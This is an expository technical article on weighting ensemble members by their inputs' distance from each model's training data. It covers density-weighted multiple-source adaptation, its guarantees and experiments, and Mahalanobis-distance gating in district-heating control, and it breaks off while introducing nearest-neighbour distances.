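# Weighting Ensemble Members by Distance from Their Training Data

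## Combining predictors with weights that depend on the input

Input-dependent weighting combines several predictive models, with each model's share of the final prediction changing from one input to the next. A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns an input into a prediction. Fitting, or training, the model means choosing those numbers so that its predictions come close to the known answers in a set of examples, called the training data. For example, a model trained on past house sales takes a house's size, age and location as its input and predicts its price.

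Suppose one model was fitted to sales of city flats and another to sales of farmhouses. For a certain flat, the first predicts 300,000 euros and the second 200,000. A sensible combination gives the first model more weight, perhaps 0.9 to the second's 0.1, and predicts 290,000 euros. For a farmhouse, the second model should get more weight.

In general there are K already trained models, the base models, written $f_1, \dots, f_K$. Fixed weights are one set of numbers $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that applies to every input. A gate is a function that takes the input x and returns one weight per base model, and the combined prediction is

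$$\bar f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, f_k(x), \qquad w_k(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x) = 1.$$

*Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2025) presents both fixed and input-dependent weights in notation similar to that used here. Its base models return probabilities for the possible answers, and the same sum mixes those probabilities. Fixed weights are the special case of a gate whose output never changes. Choosing a single model for each input is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the combination always lies between the lowest and highest base predictions.

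### Why an average can beat its average member

The benefit of averaging has an exact size, at least for squared error (the square of the gap between prediction and truth). Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it. Take one input, with true value y, and drop x from the notation:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_k w_k (f_k - y)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2.$$

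The first sum is the weighted mean of the members' squared errors. The second is the weighted spread of their predictions around the combined prediction, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. Since the spread cannot be negative, the combination's squared error is never larger than the members' weighted average, and it is smaller whenever members with positive weight disagree.

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof in full, using only basic algebra. Each member's error, $f_k - y$, equals $(f_k - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$. Squaring this sum and taking the weighted mean over the members produces a cross term, $2(\bar f - y)$ times the weighted mean of $f_k - \bar f$. The cross term is zero because $\bar f$ is the weighted mean of the $f_k$ and the weights sum to one. The members' weighted mean squared error therefore equals the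 spread plus the squared error of the combination, and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the identity.

Now let two models predict 2 and 6 when the truth is 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1.

| Weights on 2 and 6 | Combined prediction | Weighted mean error | Weighted spread | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

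With equal weights, the average has an error of 5 − 4 = 1, while its members have a mean error of 5. But the model that predicts 6 also has an error of 1, so averaging does no better here than using that model alone. The identity compares the combination with its average member, so it doesn't guarantee that the combination will match or beat the best one. In the other two rows, giving more weight to the better model removes the error, and giving more weight to the worse one quadruples it.

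Krogh and Vedelsby stress that the spread can be computed from the predictions alone, so it can be estimated on unlabelled inputs. It is also a lower bound on the members' weighted mean error, so a wide spread proves that some member is wrong. Members can also agree on a wrong answer, so a narrow spread does not prove that they are right.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity from squared error to a wider family of losses that includes the log score, a common way of grading probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to a crowd of AI forecasters answering yes-or-no questions.

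The evidence suggests that more disagreement among the base models does not mean more gain from a gate. In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) moved pools of five frozen regression models (models that predict a number) to new data in 12 settings. They compared the best fixed weights with weights fitted separately in up to eight regions of the input space. The amount of disagreement in a pool had no visible relation to the gain from regional weights (rank correlation 0.02). In a simulation, raising the general diversity of the pool cut the loss of the best fixed weights by 0.058 but that of the best regional weights by only 0.022, so the advantage of regional weights shrank. Any kind of disagreement can help a fixed average, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but a gate needs models that stay accurate in different regions.

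### What changes when the data shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the training data came from and the target distribution, the one on which people use the model. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a shop's recommendation system that works all winter but keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas.

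In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes after training, but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may later receive only cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but cartoons were rare or absent in training.

The label rule itself can also change, and the usual name for that is concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the sorting of news into local and world news: the same article is local for a newspaper in one town and not for a newspaper elsewhere. (A further kind, label shift, arises when the labels change in frequency while the inputs typical of each label stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.)

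A gate that uses only inputs cannot respond to a change in the label rule, however well it measures distance. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the words "cat" and "dog" swap meanings. Every input still lies among the training data, but every formerly correct prediction is now wrong. Weighting by distance is a response to covariate shift, and it assumes that the label rule has not changed or that each region keeps the rule its own model learned.

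A model can fail away from its training data because fitting reduces error on the training examples and doesn't directly constrain predictions elsewhere. Suppose the true rule is $y = x^2$ and the model can only be a straight line. The best line for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is $x - 1/6$, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At $x = 3$ it predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9. More flexible models bend in less predictable ways outside their data, but their errors there have the same cause. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes this problem in traffic signals, where a neural network controls the lights based on the number of vehicles in each lane, and a change in traffic volume moves those counts away from the ones in training.

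A second line, fitted to inputs between 2 and 3, is $5x - 37/6$. It too stays within 1/6 of the truth on its own range, but at x = 0 it is off by more than 6. Weighting the two lines equally gives an error of about 3.2 at both 0 and 3. A gate that gives all the weight to the first line at 0 and to the second at 3 reduces the error to 1/6 at both points. Gating can't help at x = 1.5, in the gap between the two training ranges, where both lines predict 1.33 but the truth is 2.25. The spread there is zero, so changing the weights doesn't change the combined prediction.

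### Where a model was trained and where it is accurate

A gate can weight a base model by its training density at x or by its local competence. Training density is how probable x is under the distribution the model was trained on, and local competence is how accurate the model is near x. The two coincide in the example of the two lines and are easy to confuse.

Slavutsky and colleagues describe one method of each kind. Woods and colleagues, in 1997, found the examples nearest to a new input, checked how accurate each classifier had been on them, and let the best one decide. Chan and van der Schaar, in 2022, gave more weight to models whose training domains better cover the new input. The first approach needs labelled examples close to the input, while density requires only inputs. This is the main reason to use density, since labels from the new region are often unavailable when the data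 has just shifted.

Density, however, is only a proxy for whether a model is right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined how good a proxy it is in a related problem, deciding when to reject a single model's prediction. They call the set of inputs on which a model is right its scope, and point out two ways in which the scope differs from the region of the training data.

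A model can be accurate on inputs far from its training data. One image classifier was 94% accurate on ordinary test pictures, 80% accurate when their brightness was doubled, and 38% accurate when it was quadrupled. There is no obvious brightness at which the pictures stop resembling the training set.

A model can also be wrong close to its training data, or even on it. The same classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong. Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every picture from outside the training distribution and accepts every picture from inside it. Even when the outside pictures showed only unfamiliar kinds of object, which the classifier could not get right, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on pictures from inside the distribution. When the outside pictures were brightened,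 blurred or coarsened, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem for a gate, because a gate only has to rank several models against each other, while a rejection rule has to determine whether one model is right. If an input is hard for all the models, misjudging its difficulty does no harm. A wrong ranking does, for instance when the gate favours a crude model with abundant data near x over a much better model whose data is a little further off but which generalises well enough to be more accurate there.

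Distance from training data can help only where the base models have different source domains. If every base model was trained on the same data, the training densities are equal at every input, so the gate returns equal weights and the ensemble reduces to a plain average. The models may still differ in local competence. Zhou and Lin's pools consisted of five kinds of model fitted to the same source data, so the regional gains they measured came entirely from differences in competence.

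It is hard to establish which part of the input space a model was trained on. Many out-of-distribution detectors measure distance between a network's internal features rather than between the inputs themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such a detector identifies inputs that produce unusual features, and that an input from a very different distribution may produce ordinary ones.

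### Mixtures of experts and stacking

Input-dependent weighting grew out of two methods published a year apart. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network that turned each input into positive weights summing to one. Earlier systems had reduced the error of the blended output, which led each expert to cancel the errors left by the others. Jacobs and colleagues proposed reducing the weighted mean of the experts' own errors instead, which drops the spread term from the identity above, and in their simulations used a variant that worked better. Each expert then had to produce the whole answer itself, and the experts came to specialise. On recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, some experts learned to separate one pair of similar vowels and some the other, and all but two or three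 experts finished with a weight of practically zero. The second method is stacking, which Wolpert (1992) introduced in *Stacked Generalization*. Wolpert withheld one example, fitted every base model to the rest, recorded their predictions for the withheld example, and repeated this for each example in turn. These predictions, paired with the right answers, became the training data for a second model that combines the base models. In *Stacked Regressions*, Breiman (1996) used a simple form of stacking that is still common, a weighted sum with non-negative weights fitted by least squares.

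In a mixture of experts, the gate and the experts are trained together, so training itself creates the regions in which each expert is good. In stacking, the base models stay fixed, and the combining step can only exploit differences that already exist between them. It has to learn from held-out predictions, because a model's accuracy on its own training examples overstates its accuracy on new ones. Combining models that other people have already trained on different data is a problem of this second kind. Slavutsky and colleagues also keep their base models fixed, but they call the weighted sum a mixture of experts because of its form.

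Wolpert's article also uses distance from training data. In a variant for a single base model, a second model receives the input and the vector from it to the nearest training example, and learns to predict the base model's error. Wolpert then subtracted half the predicted error from the base model's prediction, "just to be conservative".

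## Weighting each model by its training density, and why fixed weights fail

The most direct way to build a gate from training data is to weight each base model by its training density at x. The theory comes from multiple-source adaptation, a problem that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh posed in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (2008).

There are K source domains. Domain k has a base model $f_k$ and an input distribution $D_k$, so $D_k(x)$ is the model's training density at x. Each base model's average loss on its own domain is at most some small number ε, where the loss is any chosen measure of error, such as squared error. The target distribution is a mixture of the domains, in which an input comes from domain k with probability $\lambda_k$. In the house-price example, one region's sales might be 70% flats and 30% farmhouses, and the next region's 20% and 80%. The proportions $\lambda_1,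 \dots, \lambda_K$ are unknown, and the aim is a single combined predictor that does well whatever they are.

It is often impossible to pool all the training data and fit one model instead. Mansour and colleagues mention speech recognition, where the recordings used to train a model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and may no longer exist by the time someone wants to combine models. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) adds the case of hospitals, which may be free to share a trained model but not the patient data used to train it. Pooling also requires deciding how much data to include from each domain, and the right amounts depend on the unknown proportions.

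### Two inputs that defeat every fixed average

Suppose the only possible inputs are a and b, and the right answer is 0 at a and 1 at b. Model 0's training domain contains only a, and the model always predicts 0. Model 1's training domain contains only b, and the model always predicts 1. Each model makes no errors on its own domain, so ε is zero.

Now give model 1 a fixed weight w and model 0 the rest. The combination predicts w at both inputs. If the target is an equal mixture of the two domains, the expected squared error is

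$$\tfrac12 w^2 + \tfrac12 (1-w)^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(w - \tfrac12\right)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14.$$

No choice of w brings the squared error below 1/4, and the best choice, w = 1/2, gives a prediction of 1/2 every time. Mansour and colleagues gave the example with absolute error, where every w has an error of exactly 1/2. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) gave the squared-error version in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*.

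Fixed weights fail even when the proportions are known. If a share λ of the inputs are b, the best weight on model 1 is λ, and the remaining error is λ(1 − λ). For a 90/10 mixture the error is 0.09, even though neither model makes errors on its own domain.

Weighting by density eliminates the error. At a, model 0 has a training density of 1 and model 1 has a density of 0, so model 0 gets all the weight and the combination predicts 0. At b, the densities are reversed, so the combination predicts 1. This weighting also works for every mixture, because the weights don't depend on the mixture's proportions.

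Fixed weights fail similarly under the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer. Suppose each of K domains has a single input and its own label, and each of K models gives probability 1 to its own domain's label. With fixed weights, the ensemble gives the right answer in domain k probability $w_k$. At least one weight is no larger than 1/K, so the loss is at least log K in some domain. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, prove the counterpart for generative models on non-overlapping domains.

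These are worst cases, in which the domains share no inputs and each model is as wrong as possible outside its own domain. They show that fixed weights can fail badly even when every base model is perfect on its own domain. In the tests on real data below, the failures are much milder.

### The distribution-weighted rule

The general rule, in the form that Hoffman and colleagues use, is

$$w_k(x) = \frac{z_k D_k(x) + \eta\, U(x)/K}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j D_j(x) + \eta\, U(x)}.$$

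Here $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are non-negative numbers that sum to one and stay the same for every input, U is the uniform distribution over all possible inputs, and η is a small positive number. The weights depend on x only through the densities. The z's set a fixed preference among the domains, which affects the weights mostly where the densities are close.

To see why this is a sensible rule, leave out the uniform term and suppose for a moment that the proportions λ are known, so that one can set z = λ. By Bayes' rule, $w_k(x)$ is then the probability that x came from domain k. The loss of the combination is at most ε, and the proof is one line. Write $\ell_k(x)$ for the loss of model k at x, and $D_\lambda(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k D_k(x)$ for the density of the target. For a convex loss, such as squared error or the log score, the loss of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the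 losses (for squared error, this is the identity of Krogh and Vedelsby with the spread left out). The combination's expected loss is therefore at most

$$\sum_x D_\lambda(x) \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k D_k(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}\, \ell_k(x) \;=\; \sum_k \lambda_k \sum_x D_k(x)\, \ell_k(x) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

When each model is weighted by its training density, the target density cancels, leaving only each model's average loss on its own domain, which is small by assumption. Fixed weights don't produce this cancellation, so the errors a model makes in other domains count in full.

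Where every training density is zero, the uniform term makes the gate give every model equal weight. Without it, the rule would divide zero by zero. The term also makes the combined predictor change smoothly with z, which the later argument for choosing z depends on.

### A worked example with overlapping domains

In most applications the domains overlap, and the weights change gradually between them. Let model 1's training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 3.5, written N(5, 3.5²), and let model 2's follow N(15, 3.5²). The ratio of the two densities at x is

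$$\frac{D_1(x)}{D_2(x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(x-15)^2 - (x-5)^2}{2 \times 3.5^2}\right) = e^{\,0.816\,(10 - x)}.$$

With equal z and a negligible uniform term, model 1's weight is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. At x = 8, the ratio is 5.12, so the weight is 5.12/6.12, or 0.84. The last column of the table shows the effect of a strong preference for domain 1.

| Input x | Weight on model 1, equal z | Weight on model 1, z = (0.9, 0.1) |
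|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Changing z shifts the whole curve sideways. With z at 0.9 for model 1 and 0.1 for model 2, the point where the models have equal weight moves from 10 to about 12.7, but model 2 still has most of the weight in the middle of its own data.

Density ratios can also be extreme far from all the training data. At x = 30 in the example, more than four standard deviations from the centre of model 2's data, the ratio is more extreme than anywhere in the table. Model 2 therefore gets practically all the weight, although neither model was trained on inputs like this one. The uniform term prevents this. If U covers −20 to 40 and η is 0.01, model 2's weight at 30 drops to 0.52, while every weight in the table changes by less than 0.01.

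### Choosing z for an unknown target

Since λ is unknown, z has to be chosen without it. Mansour and colleagues prove that setting all values of z equal guarantees only a loss of at most Kε, and that the loss can come close to this bound for some problems.

An example with two models and absolute error shows how the choice of z affects the combined prediction. Domain 2 consists entirely of input a, where model 2 is off by 0.1. Domain 1 has a tenth of its inputs at a, where model 1 is off by 1 in the same direction, and the rest at b, where model 1 is exact. Each model therefore has an average error of 0.1 on its own domain. With equal z, the gate gives model 1 a weight of 0.1/1.1 at a, or about 0.09, and the combined prediction there is off by 0.18. On a target that consists only of domain 2, that is nearly twice the error of model 2 alone. Setting z to 0.01 for model 1 and 0.99 for model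 2 reduces the error at a to 0.101. Model 1 still gets all the weight at b, because model 2 has no training density there. The average error of the combination is then at most 0.101 on every mixture of the two domains.

Mansour and colleagues show that a good z always exists. The idea is to look for a z at which no domain has a loss noticeably above the average. Write $L_k(z)$ for the loss of the combined predictor on domain k, and $\gamma$ for the average of these losses with weights z. Consider the following adjustment, where η′ is another small positive number:

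$$z_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{z_k L_k(z) + \eta'/K}{\gamma + \eta'}.$$

It raises z for domains with above-average loss and lowers it for domains with below-average loss, apart from a small pull towards equal values. The new z's are still positive and sum to one.

Because of the uniform term, the losses vary continuously with z, so the adjustment does too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from such a set of weights into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point $z_k^{\text{new}} = z_k$, and rearranging gives

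$$L_k(z) = \gamma + \eta' - \frac{\eta'}{K z_k} \;\le\; \gamma + \eta'.$$

So every domain's loss is at most a hair above the average. (It can be well below, if that domain's z is tiny, as happens with domain 1 in the example just given.)

It remains to show that the average γ is small. This average is the loss on the mixture with proportions z, and for that mixture the gate uses the correct proportions. The argument for known proportions therefore gives γ ≤ ε + ηM, where M is the largest possible loss. The loss on any other mixture is a weighted average of the $L_k$, so it is at most ε + ηM + η′. Making η and η′ small brings this bound as close to ε as one likes. The same z works for every mixture, and it can be chosen without any knowledge of the target.

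Mansour and colleagues point out that the balancing step works just as well for fixed weights. In the example with inputs a and b, equal fixed weights balance the two domains, with a squared error of 1/4 on each. The density weights matter in the last step, where they make the common loss low.

### Computing z

Brouwer's theorem proves that a suitable z exists but doesn't show how to find it. In *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) note that the original work did not provide a method either, and that its experiments set z to the target's true proportions. They supplied an algorithm for squared error, and their 2018 paper extended it to the log score.

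The algorithm searches for the z that minimises the gap between the worst domain's loss and the z-weighted average loss. This gap can't be negative, since the largest of several numbers is never below their average, and the fixed-point argument shows that it can be made arbitrarily close to zero. So if the search ends with a gap near zero, it has found a global optimum.

The gap isn't a convex function of z, so ordinary descent could get stuck. Hoffman and colleagues write each domain's excess loss as one convex function minus another. At each step they replace the subtracted function with its tangent at the current z, which leaves a convex problem that standard software can solve. The solution becomes the z for the next step. This procedure is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, but in their artificial problems, where the densities were known exactly, the gap went to zero from every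 starting point they tried. On the image tasks the search took seconds on one processor.

The search requires an estimate of the combined predictor's loss in each source domain, usually from some labelled examples, but no data from the target domain. In one task, Hoffman and colleagues used no real labels; they generated 10,000 sentences per domain from a simple language model and used the base models' predictions as labels.

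### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee of a loss near ε on every mixture depends on a shared label rule, a target that is one of the mixtures, and correct densities.

The proof for known proportions treats the loss of model k at x as one number, whichever domain x came from. This no longer holds if the same input has different labels in different domains. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012), a follow-up first presented in 2009, quantifies the effect. If each source's label rule has an average loss of at most τ against the target's rule, on the target's inputs, then the bound grows by Kτ. This increase is small when the rules nearly agree, but it makes the bound useless when they conflict.

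For classifiers, Hoffman and colleagues avoided the shared rule by weighting each model by the joint density of the input and the label. The resulting scores for the possible labels need not sum to one, and if they are rescaled to do so, the worst-case log loss can again be as high as log K, the same as for fixed weights.

When the target is not a mixture of the sources, the bound depends on how far outside it lies. The measure is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number α. In exponential form, for a target P and a distribution Q, it is

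$$d_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

It equals 1 when P and Q are the same and grows as P puts probability where Q has little. At α = 2 it is the average of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from P, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the largest value of that ratio. If d is the divergence from the target to the closest mixture of the sources, the bound for any α above 1 is

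$$\text{loss on the target} \;\le\; \big[(\varepsilon + \delta)\, d\,\big]^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\, M^{1/\alpha},$$

with δ as small as one likes. For a target inside the family, d is 1 for every α, and letting α grow brings back the original guarantee.

Outside the family, the bound loosens quickly. In the earlier example with domains N(5, 3.5²) and N(15, 3.5²), if each base model has a loss of 0.01 on its own domain and no loss can exceed 1, the most favourable α gives a bound of about 0.05 for a target at N(17, 3.5²), a shift of 2 from the nearest source. For a target at N(25, 3.5²), the best bound is 0.98, which is almost no guarantee. If the target includes inputs that are impossible under every source, d is infinite.

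Mansour and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved by much in general. Their construction takes a single model and shifts the target's probability onto exactly the inputs where the model is wrong. Real shifts seldom target a model's errors this precisely, so the actual loss may be far below the bound. Density weights alone do not solve the separate problem of handling inputs outside all the sources.

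Errors in the densities enter the bound in the same way. In practice one has only an estimate $\hat D_k$ of each training density, and Hoffman and colleagues replace ε by the largest value, over the domains, of

$$\hat\varepsilon_k = \big[\varepsilon\, d_\alpha(\hat D_k \,\|\, D_k)\big]^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha} M^{1/\alpha}.$$

They also measure the target's distance from mixtures of the estimated densities instead of the true domains. This term can become very large if an estimate spreads probability over inputs that never occur in its domain. The bound is probably too pessimistic here, though, because the weights depend almost entirely on the ratios between the estimated densities. If every estimate at x is too low by the same factor, the gate hardly changes, but it goes wrong when the estimates rank the domains in the wrong order.

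### The experiments of 2018

Hoffman and colleagues tested the rule on three tasks, using models that are old and small by today's standards. The first task was recognising digits, with one neural network for each of three collections: photographs of house numbers (73,257 training images) and two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST (60,000) and USPS (7,291). They estimated each domain's density from the internal features of that domain's own network, and fitted z on 200 labelled images per domain. The targets were each test set alone, each pair, and all three together.

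The second task, Office, was to sort photographs of office objects into 31 categories. The photographs came from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera. The third task was to predict the ratings, from 1 to 5, that went with reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware.

| Task | Best single model | Equal weights | Density weights | One model on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mean accuracy over 7 targets | 78.8% | 84.0% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
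| Office, mean accuracy over 7 targets | 70.7% | 81.6% | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, squared error on all four domains mixed | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.61 | not tested |

On digits, density weighting beat equal weights by more than ten points and matched a network trained on all the data, without retraining the base models. Most of the gain came from targets that included house numbers. On house numbers alone, equal weights scored 75.7%, because two networks trained only on handwriting outvoted the one trained on house numbers, and density weights scored 91.4%. On MNIST alone the gap was smaller, with 91.3% for equal weights and 98.8% for density weights. House numbers are colour photographs and the other two sets are greyscale, so these domains are presumably easy to tell apart, which is the best case for this kind of gate.

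The house-number and USPS networks scored 92.3% and 96.6% on their own domains, each about a point above the gate. Someone who knows the target is a single source domain may do better with that domain's model.

The gains on Office were smaller, averaging three points over equal weights. Equal weights were within a point of density weights on the webcam and digital-camera pictures. Most of the gain came from the Amazon pictures, where equal weights scored 69.7% and density weights 75.2%.

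On the review task, Hoffman and colleagues also tested density weights against a stronger baseline for mixtures of two domains. This baseline used fixed weights equal to the target's true proportions, which nobody would know in practice, and density weights still had lower error. The published version adds that using the true proportions as z in the density rule almost always gave the same performance as using the z from their algorithm, so not knowing the target made almost no difference on these data.

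The review result depended on how the densities were estimated. In 2018 the estimates came from language models that count pairs of adjacent words. Cortes and colleagues reran the task in 2020 with kernel density estimation, which adds up small bumps of probability, one placed on each training example. Density weights and equal weights then tied on the four-domain mixture at an error of 1.65, and density weights did worse on DVD reviews alone, 1.88 against 1.75. Replacing the densities with a classifier that predicts which domain an input came from lowered the error on the mixture to 1.59, so the weak point was the density estimate rather than the weighting rule.

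In the image experiments, the densities also had no common scale, because each domain's density was estimated on features from a different network. The fitted z can absorb a constant difference in scale between domains, which may partly explain why the method worked as well as it did.

The tests also lack some comparisons that matter for deciding whether to use such a gate. On the image tasks, the only fixed weights tested were equal ones. Hoffman and colleagues could have used the 600 labelled digits they used for fitting z to fit better fixed weights or to train a gate directly, but they report neither. The NIPS (2018) conference accepted the paper and published its reviews, which raise similar complaints. One reviewer found the evidence not convincing enough without comparisons against other adaptation methods. Another asked where to find both a good model and a density estimate for every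 domain, and accepted the reply but still wanted broader experiments.

The largest omission in the 2018 tests is that every target was a mixture of the source domains. No digits came from a fourth collection and no reviews from a fifth kind of product, so the results don't cover any distribution shift beyond a change in the proportions of familiar data. Mansour and colleagues had already run a small, harder test in their follow-up. They trained one model on each of two review categories, tested on an equal mixture of the other two, and found that the density-weighted combination could do significantly better than either model alone. They did not report results for a plain average of the two models. Averaging alone often beats both members, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the densities.

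## Measuring how far an input lies from a model's training data

The guarantee for density weights assumes correct densities, and on the product reviews a poor density estimate cancelled the gate's advantage. Methods for measuring density or distance differ in how well they work and in what a model's owner must provide. Some need only a mean and a covariance matrix, while others need the training inputs.

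### Mahalanobis distance

The straight-line (Euclidean) distance from x to the average training input ignores the shape of the data. Mahalanobis distance takes the shape into account. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean of model k's training inputs and $\Sigma_k$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The squared distance is

$$T_k^2(x) = (x-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (x-\mu_k).$$

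With a single feature, T is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

Suppose a model's training data describes houses by floor area and number of rooms, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. For a house at (a, b), the formula becomes $T^2 = (a^2 + b^2 - 1.8\,ab)/0.19$.

| House | Area | Rooms | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
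|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, many rooms | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Fairly large, few rooms | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The fairly large house is closer in a straight line but more than twice as far by Mahalanobis distance. Its area and room count are each ordinary, but larger houses in the training data have more rooms, so the combination is rare.

Checking the range of each feature separately can miss inputs that lie far from the training data. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, uses artificial data points whose features all stay within their observed ranges. In one scenario, a Mahalanobis filter still removed 85,025 of 139,680 points as too far from the experimental data. The study treats the filter as a heuristic rather than a formal boundary of where its models are valid.

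A model's owner can share what the measure requires without sharing any individual records. For d features, the owner supplies d means and d(d+1)/2 variances and covariances, which is only 27 numbers for six features. For the 784 pixels of a small image, the count exceeds 308,000, and the covariance matrix has no stable inverse if there are too few training examples.

Mahalanobis distance also treats the data as a single elliptical cloud. If half of a model's training inputs lie near 0 and half near 10, the mean is 5, so an input at 5 has a distance of zero even though no training input lies near it.

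A common variant for neural networks measures the distance from the network's internal features for an input to the mean features of each class. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds a clear violation of this assumption, because the lengths of the feature vectors vary differently from what the fitted normal distributions imply. This mismatch makes the distance worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the paper proposes normalising the features first.

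### Mahalanobis weights for a heating network

The simplest way to turn these distances into weights is to make each weight proportional to the inverse of the squared distance:

$$w_k(x) = \frac{1/T_k^2(x)}{\sum_{j} 1/T_j^2(x)}.$$

A tiny constant added to each $T^2$ prevents division by zero. In the earlier example with training inputs from N(5, 3.5²) and N(15, 3.5²), this rule gives model 1 a weight of 0.84 at x = 8, the same as density weighting. The two rules differ far from the data. At x = 30, inverse distance gives model 2 a weight of 0.74, whereas density weighting without the uniform term gave it practically all the weight. Normal densities fall exponentially with $T^2$, so their ratio becomes very large, while the ratio of the distances stays moderate.

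Weighting by inverse distance favours models with scattered training data, a flaw that density weighting lacks. Suppose model A's training inputs follow N(0, 1) and model B's follow N(3, 10²). The input x = 2 is two standard deviations from A's mean but only a tenth of one from B's, so weighting by inverse squared distance gives B 99.8% of the weight. Density weighting would give A 58%, because A's training density at x = 2 is higher than B's.

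Two papers from 2025 apply the inverse-distance rule to a simulated district heating network, in which one station heats water for five consumers. In *Learning, fast and slow*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2025) trained one neural network on a week with heat demands between 100 and 300 kW and another on a week between 150 and 350 kW. The gate's inputs were the supply temperature and the five demands. The test covered two days, one in each range.

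| Predictor | Fit (100% is perfect) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Low-demand network alone | 48.6% | 0.012 |
| High-demand network alone | 42.0% | 0.010 |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1% | 0.020 |
| Equal weights | 54.1% | 0.021 |
| Mahalanobis weights | 69.5% | 0.604 |

The gate gained 15 points over equal weights. It took about 30 times as long, but that hardly matters when a step lasts five minutes. Its lead over the network trained on both weeks is weaker evidence for the gate, because that network scored below one trained on half the data. The network was probably a poor fit, and a better-fitted one might have closed some of the gap.

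The test also stayed within conditions that one of the networks had in its training data. Boca de Giuli and colleagues use the same distance to detect new conditions. For each model, they set a threshold below which 99.73% of its reference distances fall. If the ensemble's errors become abnormal and the current inputs' distance exceeds the threshold for every model, the system trains a new model. It trained the high-demand network this way when demand rose and the low-demand network's fit fell from 71.2% to 26.3%.

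The second paper uses the ensemble inside a controller. At every step, the controller plans supply temperatures and storage flows for the next 72 steps (six hours) to keep costs down, then carries out the first step. A gate that relies on past errors can't adjust its weights within the plan, because the errors for future steps aren't known yet. Mahalanobis weights can be adjusted because they depend only on inputs, which the controller either chooses or has forecasts for. Boca de Giuli, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control and Moving Horizon Estimation*, compared four ways of setting the weights and a simple rule that uses no predictions over three simulated days.

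| Weights | Energy cost | Temperature violations (squared, summed) |
|---|---|---|
| No predictive model | €5,965 | 0 |
| Equal | €5,709 | 46.8 |
| Fitted to the last 100 steps by least squares | €5,547 | 31.6 |
| Mahalanobis, constant within each plan | €5,550 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis, changing within each plan | €5,495 | 0 |

The saving is 3.7% compared with equal weights but less than 1% compared with least squares. A more useful gain is that the Mahalanobis controllers stayed within the temperature limits. These results all come from one simulated network with two base models.

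### Distance to the k-th nearest training point

A direct way to handle clusters and odd shapes is to measure how far x is from actual training points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) does this on a network's features. It scales each feature vector to length one, giving z, and computes

$$r(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

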